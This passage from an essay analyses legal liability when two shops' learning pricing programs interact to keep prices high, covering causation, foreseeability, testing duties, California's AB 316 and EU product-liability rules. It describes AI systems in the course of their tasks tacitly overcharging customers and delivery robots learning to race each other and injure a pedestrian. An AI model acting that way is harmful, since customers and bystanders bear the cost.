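**Causation.** Lawyers usually start with the *but-for test*, under which an action is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The price would be $1.47 without Ash's program, and also without Birch's. The same is true of each designer's work, provided that the shop would not have bought a similar program elsewhere. Each shop and each designer is therefore a cause of the whole harm. If each of the four paid for all the harm it could have prevented, they would pay a total of $1,000 a day for overcharges of $250.

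Equal shares would give the right total, but they depend on how the firms organise their business. With two shops and two designers, each of the four pays $62.50 a day. If Ash had written its own program, there would be only three parties, and Birch's share would rise to $83.33 even though Birch had done nothing differently.

The but-for test can fail completely with three shops. If a third shop, Cedar, also runs a learner, and any two of the three learners are enough to keep prices high, then removing any one would not lower prices. No shop is then a but-for cause of the harm, although together they caused it. Many courts handle such cases by asking whether each contribution was a substantial factor in the harm.

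The law has long dealt with a similar problem, because dogs that behave well alone may attack in a pack. In 1931 Britain's House of Lords ruled on two dogs with different owners that had attacked a flock of sheep together, and held each owner liable for the whole loss. But a statute already made owners liable for injured sheep without proof of carelessness, so the judges did not have to ask what either owner could have foreseen.

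**Foreseeability.** Researchers have been publishing experiments on learning programs that raise prices for years, so a designer in 2026 can hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable. Predicting what a particular pair will do is much harder. To use Hilbert's example of the die, suppose that Ash and Birch each roll one and harm occurs only when both show a six. If the dice are independent, this happens one time in 36. But if they can influence each other, as learners do, each may still show a six one time in six while the pair shows a double six anywhere between never and one time in six. Each manufacturer could therefore know its own die's odds and still not know how often the pair will cause harm. Hilbert's manufacturer is responsible for the odds because it chose them, but nobody chose the odds of a double six.

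Either shop can end the harm on any day by setting its price by hand, and either designer may be able to end it with an update. Matthias's argument therefore fails for this pair in one respect, because several people have enough control to stop the harm, though they lack a reason to use it. Ash earns $322 a day, instead of the $223 it would earn at competitive prices. It can see its profit but not what the price would be without Birch's program.

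In the first few weeks, there may be a real culpability gap, since neither shop knows what is happening. The gap can end if a customer group shows both shops the figures and they carry on, because they are then choosing the higher price. Whether they deserve blame still depends on whether a seller owes its customers a competitive price. A shopkeeper who set the same price by hand would probably face little criticism.

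### If both shops use the same vendor

Now suppose one vendor sold both programs. It may know the shops compete, and it can run copies of their programs together before selling them. It can also correct both with one update.

| | Would the harm have happened without it? | Could it have foreseen the harm? | Could it stop the harm alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program's designer | Probably not | In general, but not for this rival | Probably, with an update |
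| One shop | Probably not | Only if someone warned it or it studied the market | Yes, on any day |
| Shared vendor | Probably not | Yes, by testing the two programs together | Yes, with an update |

Having one vendor for both algorithms therefore removes most of the difficulty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour designing systems to keep people in *meaningful human control*, which partly requires people who understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. When the algorithms have separate designers, there may be nobody who understands the pair. A shared vendor has access to everything it would need to understand them, so if nobody there has looked, the vendor has failed in its duty.

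The same reasoning applies to California's suit against OpenAI, where one company owned every agent and had seen earlier warnings. That case is easier than Ash and Birch's, although the agents' behaviour was far more complicated.

### How much does a designer have to foresee?

Hilbert argues that foreseeing a category of harm is enough to make someone responsible, which matches how courts usually treat accidents. A driver who speeds past a school can't avoid blame by saying they didn't know which child would step out.

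Whether a designer could have foreseen an outcome depends on how broadly the outcome is described. Anyone can foresee that two programs might interact badly, and if that were enough, everyone who deployed a learning algorithm would be responsible for almost anything that happened when it interacted with another. But if designers had to foresee the exact rival and the exact price, they would almost never be responsible.

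A reasonable middle position is to ask whether the warning would have told the designer what to do differently. "Programs may interact badly" is too vague to do that, but a designer who is warned that programs can get stuck at high prices if they update only the price they charged can have the program evaluate other prices as well. By this standard, the two firms in the matching pennies example, whose programs both happened to update at midnight, would not be to blame at first. An engineer who knew that simultaneous updates can spiral and that the rival's program also updated at midnight would have less of an excuse.

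### Would testing with strangers help?

The law could require designers to test their pricing programs with unfamiliar ones before selling them. A useful test would have to let both programs keep learning and measure prices only after they had settled. Trained programs mostly charge low prices when first paired with an unfamiliar program, so nearly all would pass a test that measured prices immediately, but high prices can return as the programs adapt to each other.

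It would also need many partners. Suppose that one possible rival in 50 would produce high prices with Ash's program. A designer who tried 20 randomly chosen partners would miss the problem two times in three, and would need 149 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Rivals are unlikely to hand over their software, so a regulator or independent laboratory might have to hold copies of it. With 20 programs on the market, it would have 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to test, and updates would require further tests.

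Whether the tests are worth running depends on who pays for them. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm. Ash and Birch's overcharges come to about $91,000 a year. With a 2 per cent chance of meeting the wrong rival, one shop's program causes an expected harm of about $1,800 a year, so requiring that shop to spend $20,000 on tests would be unreasonable. A designer who sells the program to 100 shops in different towns is responsible for an expected harm of about $180,000 a year, which would justify the same tests, so the duty to test fits designers and vendors better than shops.

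At present, a designer who tests and finds a problem can no longer say it was unforeseeable, so not testing preserves that defence. If testing were compulsory, failing to test would itself be a breach of duty.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

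Defendants had rarely tried this argument, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of it succeeding. The best-known attempt was by Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterward. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

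Business groups feared that California's bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), legislators amended it in September 2025 to make clear that defendants can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The law also does not make companies liable for every harm their AI causes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) states that the bill leaves the basis for liability unchanged, so a victim who alleges negligence must still show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the harm. The committee thought the bill could matter most when nobody wanted what an AI did and nobody can trace it to a design choice.

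Ash and Birch's case comes close to that description, but the law would change little in it. Ash could not argue that its program raised the price by itself. It could still make its best arguments, which are that the program is harmless without Birch's, that Ash could not have foreseen how the two would interact, and that Birch was equally at fault. Ash would have to blame Birch rather than Birch's program, because the provision on shared fault refers to a "person or entity". If Birch also took reasonable care, there may be no fault to share.

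One supporter of the bill listed price collusion among the harms that AI can cause. But customers would first need a legal claim, and US antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors, which Ash and Birch don't have.

### Europe's rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It entered into force in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, as EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* records. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive counts software as a product and will apply to products that go on the market after that date.

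The directive would not help Ash and Birch's customers. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as overcharging.

Suppose instead that the shops run delivery robots. Each robot is careful when alone. But the two meet every day at the same narrow crossing, where each learns that speeding up makes the other give way. Both end up taking the crossing fast, and one knocks over a pedestrian.

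The European Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, lists factors for courts to consider when deciding whether a product is defective. These include the effect of its ability to keep learning after deployment and the effect of other products that can reasonably be expected to be used with it. The final directive kept both factors. The pedestrian could therefore argue that a robot that can learn to race its neighbours is not as safe as the public is entitled to expect. It is less clear that two rival robots on one pavement count as products used together. If a court held both manufacturers liable for the injury because their robots were defective, the pedestrian could claim full compensation from either.

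The manufacturers would still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Published research on how learners affect each other would make that defence harder to use. The directive would mostly not apply to the shops, because it is aimed at companies that make and supply products, but a shop that substantially modified its robot could count as a manufacturer.

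### The directive that Europe dropped

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for victims who sue over carelessness. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have reduced what victims had to prove about what happened inside a model. A victim would have had to show that a company had breached a duty of care, that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had caused the harm. Courts would then generally have presumed that the breach had led to the output, unless the company disproved it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

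Unlike the product rules, the proposal could have covered financial losses where national law allows claims for them. It might also have helped the pedestrian, for example by making it easier to connect a designer's failure to test with how a robot behaved at the crossing. But it would not have given a court a standard for what Ash, Birch or their designers should have done. Their customers would still have had to show that one of them was careless, and running a program that causes harm only when it interacts with someone else's program may not be careless.
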